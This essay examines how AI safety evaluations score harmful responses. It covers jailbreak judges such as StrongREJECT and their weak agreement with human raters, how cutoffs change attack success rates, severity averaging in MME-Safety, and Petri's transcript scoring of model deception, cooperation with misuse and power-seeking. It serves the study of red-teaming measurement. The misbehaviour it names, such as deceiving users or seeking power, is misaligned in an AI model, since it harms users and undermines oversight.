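A human audit from March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, was much less favourable. It collected responses from four open-weight models under attack and kept those that StrongREJECT's small trained model had scored above 0.5. People then rated 6,642 of them from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) were rated harmful. Raters counted even instructions that wouldn't work, as long as the model was trying to comply, so the low share can't be due to raters requiring instructions that work.

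The audit then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Many results were close to chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one judge's ability to separate harmful from harmless responses by Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Moving the cutoff didn't help. The judges' scores also had no clear correlation with the human ratings from 1 to 5, even when averaged across judges.

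These figures describe a deliberately hard set of cases. One judge had already flagged every response as harmful, so the set contained few of the plain refusals that judges handle well. Limiting the set to high scores also weakens any correlation. In addition, one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false flags, and an evaluator who keeps the highest score for each request will select those errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. With 1,000 flags and a confirmed share of 22%, that leaves 220 successes.

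*HarmMetric Eval* tests whether evaluators score harmful answers above harmless ones. Its collection of about 3,500 responses includes, for each harmful request, several harmful answers and eight harmless ones that are safe, irrelevant or useless. The best of nearly 20 existing evaluators earned 0.823 out of 1 on this test. Language model judges had trouble with irrelevant and useless answers, and they overrated empty promises, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing, even when prompted to treat such replies as harmless.

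ROUGE and METEOR, two much older measures that compare the wording of a response with that of a reference answer, did better than the judges. This is not a practical reason to replace judges, because the benchmark supplies a harmful reference answer for every request and a real evaluation seldom has one. But the test only requires scores to put responses in the right order. If a judge scores a response that only promises a recipe above one that gives a working recipe, no rescaling that preserves order can correct the error.

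### Where the cutoff falls

Many papers turn harm scores into a success rate by counting the responses that score at or above a cutoff. Wan and colleagues found that the choice of cutoff alone could change this rate more than threefold. One of their judges rated the 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published papers do, gave 1.3%.

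With a cutoff of 3, the judge and the human annotator each counted 48 successes. But the judge missed 16 of the responses that the annotator labelled successful and flagged 16 others. A matching total can therefore hide errors on a third of the responses that the annotator labelled successful.

Another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave success rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff that Wan and colleagues tried. Its scores were mostly 0 or 10, in effect a yes-or-no verdict, so moving the cutoff between them changed little. If only two scores occur, comparisons of means have the advantage that no order-preserving rescaling can change which model has the higher mean, because the mean depends only on how often the higher score occurs. But such a mean shows only how often responses cross the judge's boundary, not how far they go beyond it.

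The two evaluators that disagreed about which Llama model was more vulnerable differed for reasons that no rescaling could repair.

| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, 14 of which responded to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's service flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had not counted, 32 of which were refusals. After a correction for the number of tests, only the OpenAI result remained statistically significant. A significance test can rule out chance as the cause of a gap, but this gap came largely from flagged refusals.

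All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 918 of those verdicts were rejections. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator considered successful.

### Average severity in MME-Safety

An average of severity ratings can go wrong even if the ratings themselves are perfect, because it depends on which responses enter it. *MME-Safety* reports an "average harm severity" for 17 models that process images and text. It takes only the responses classified as harmful, multiplies their ratings from 0 to 10 by ten, and averages them:

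$$\text{AHS} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{harm}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harmful}} 10\,S_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the severity of response $i$ and $N_{\text{harm}}$ is the number of harmful responses. Llama-3.2V 11B's harmful responses have an average severity of 61.1, slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro's 60.0. But 34.4% of Gemini's responses were harmful, compared with 14.7% of Llama's. If harmless responses count as zero, the averages over all requests are 20.7 for Gemini and 9.0 for Llama, so Gemini scores worse and the gap is much larger.

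When average severity is calculated only over harmful responses, a model can score worse by becoming safer. Suppose a model gives two harmful responses, rated 2 and 8, for an average of 5. If its developer trains it to refuse the first request, the average rises to 8 because only the second response still counts.

It is also unclear what GPT-4o rated for the benchmark. *MME-Safety* describes it scoring the intent behind each request, but the formula refers to the severity of each response. The requests have a mean severity of 5.08, and the models gave harmful responses most often to the mildest ones. Averages based on request severity should therefore mostly be around 50 or lower, but 16 of the 17 models average above 53. The responses probably had their own ratings, with the same range but possibly a different meaning.

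Equal averages can also hide different kinds of harm. A model whose harmful responses all get a 6 (irreversible but not lethal) has an average severity of 60. So does a model with four responses at 3 and three at 10 (lethal or catastrophic). Treating the two as equal requires a decision about how many minor harms offset one catastrophe, and that decision is implicit in how the grades are numbered.

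### Petri's transcript scores

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, scores whole conversations. An auditor model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as cooperation with misuse or deception of the user. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

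Petri's judge scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 by default, though users can change the maximum. The *Scorer* documentation describes most behaviours in one line, such as acting in a way that could substantially facilitate terrorist attacks. Its example of a custom scale for power-seeking describes only the ends, with 1 for none and 10 for active attempts to acquire power, so the judge has to space the points in between itself.

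For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios with every model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic used the mean scores to compare its own models with competitors', but cautioned that the means are mainly meaningful relative to each other, because their level depends on how many scenarios could plausibly elicit the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". If only 18 of the 181 scenarios gave models any opportunity to assist terrorism, and every model scored 0 on the rest, a gap of 0.5 between two models on those 18 would shrink to about 0.05 in the overall mean. All gaps between models would shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes would stay the same.

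That caution covers the mix of scenarios, but relative comparisons also depend on the spacing of the judge's scores. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the guidance for the current version, tells users to "focus on dimension deltas rather than absolute scores", since judges are reasonably consistent within one rubric. This is good advice when a judge tends to score high or low by a constant amount, because that amount cancels out of a difference. But comparing the sizes of deltas still requires an interval scale, because unequal steps between scores don't cancel.

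The means also mix frequency with severity. A mean of 0.1 could come from a model that behaves as badly as possible in one transcript out of ten, or slightly badly in all of them. Anthropic describes higher numbers as greater prevalence, which fits the first case better.

The Petri 2.0 results include confidence intervals but don't compare the scores with human ratings. The documentation tells users who write their own scales to read a sample of transcripts and check that the scores match their expectations. Outside evidence comes from SimpleAudit's *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which describes a similar tool. It requires scores to separate safe models from unsafe ones, depend mainly on the model under test, and stabilize over repeated runs. It reports that both tools pass, although a judge whose scale has very uneven steps between scores could also pass.

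### One small gap and one large one

Souly and colleagues published mean StrongREJECT scores for three models under dozens of attacks. Under one attack, GPT-4o averaged 0.55 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.49. Whether GPT-4o was really more harmful depends on the individual scores behind these means. Two invented sets of scores would both produce them. In the first, every response is either useless and scores 0 or fully useful and scores 1, with 55% of GPT-4o's responses and 49% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scoring 1. In the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores are the same, but 80% of GPT-4o's responses score 0.5 and 20% score 0.75.

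| Test | First set: GPT-4o | First set: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second set: GPT-4o | Second set: GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Mean of squared scores | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Share scoring 0.5 or more | 55% | 49% | 100% | 49% |
| Share scoring 0.75 or more | 55% | 49% | 20% | 49% |
| Win rate, with ties as half | 53% | 47% | 51% | 49% |

A model wins a prompt when its response is the more harmful one, and the win rate in the first set assumes that the two models' scores are unrelated from prompt to prompt. GPT-4o is more harmful on every test in that set because its scores meet the dominance condition. In the second set, squaring the scores or moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 reverses the result, and the win rate is almost even. A gap of 0.06 is also small compared with the possible sampling error. Souly and colleagues calculate that a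 single mean over 313 prompts can be off by about 0.05 in the worst case, at 90% confidence.

Defenders of harm scores can reply that safety decisions seldom turn on gaps of 0.06. Under another attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.70 and Llama-3.1 70B averaged 0.05. It is possible to work out how distorted the scale would have to be to reverse that result, even without the individual scores. Let $f$ again convert scores into actual harm, with $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$, and suppose that equal steps represent more and more harm towards the top. The case most favourable to a reversal is one in which every GPT-3.5 Turbo response scores 0.70, while 5% of Llama's score 1 and the rest score 0. Llama then does more harm only if

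$$f(0.70) < 0.05$$

To reverse the large gap, a response scored 0.70 would have to contain less than a twentieth of the harm of a response scored 1. If $f$ is a power curve, its exponent would have to be above 8. Reversing the small gap requires $f(0.55) < 0.49$, and an exponent of 1.2 could be enough. If equal steps on the scale instead represent less and less harm towards the top, reversing the large gap requires the first twentieth of the scale to cover more than 70% of the harm.

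For most kinds of harm, distortions that extreme are hard to believe, so the defence is strong. It is weakest where partial help is nearly worthless. For example, weapon instructions that lack one essential step might score 0.70 but enable nothing, so $f(0.70)$ could be close to zero. An evaluator who has the individual scores can check dominance directly instead of relying on the worst case.

Wan and colleagues provide evidence that large gaps also remain when the evaluator changes. They compared two attacks on two models. All eight evaluators found the same attack far more successful on both models, but they disagreed on the size of the gap, which ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.
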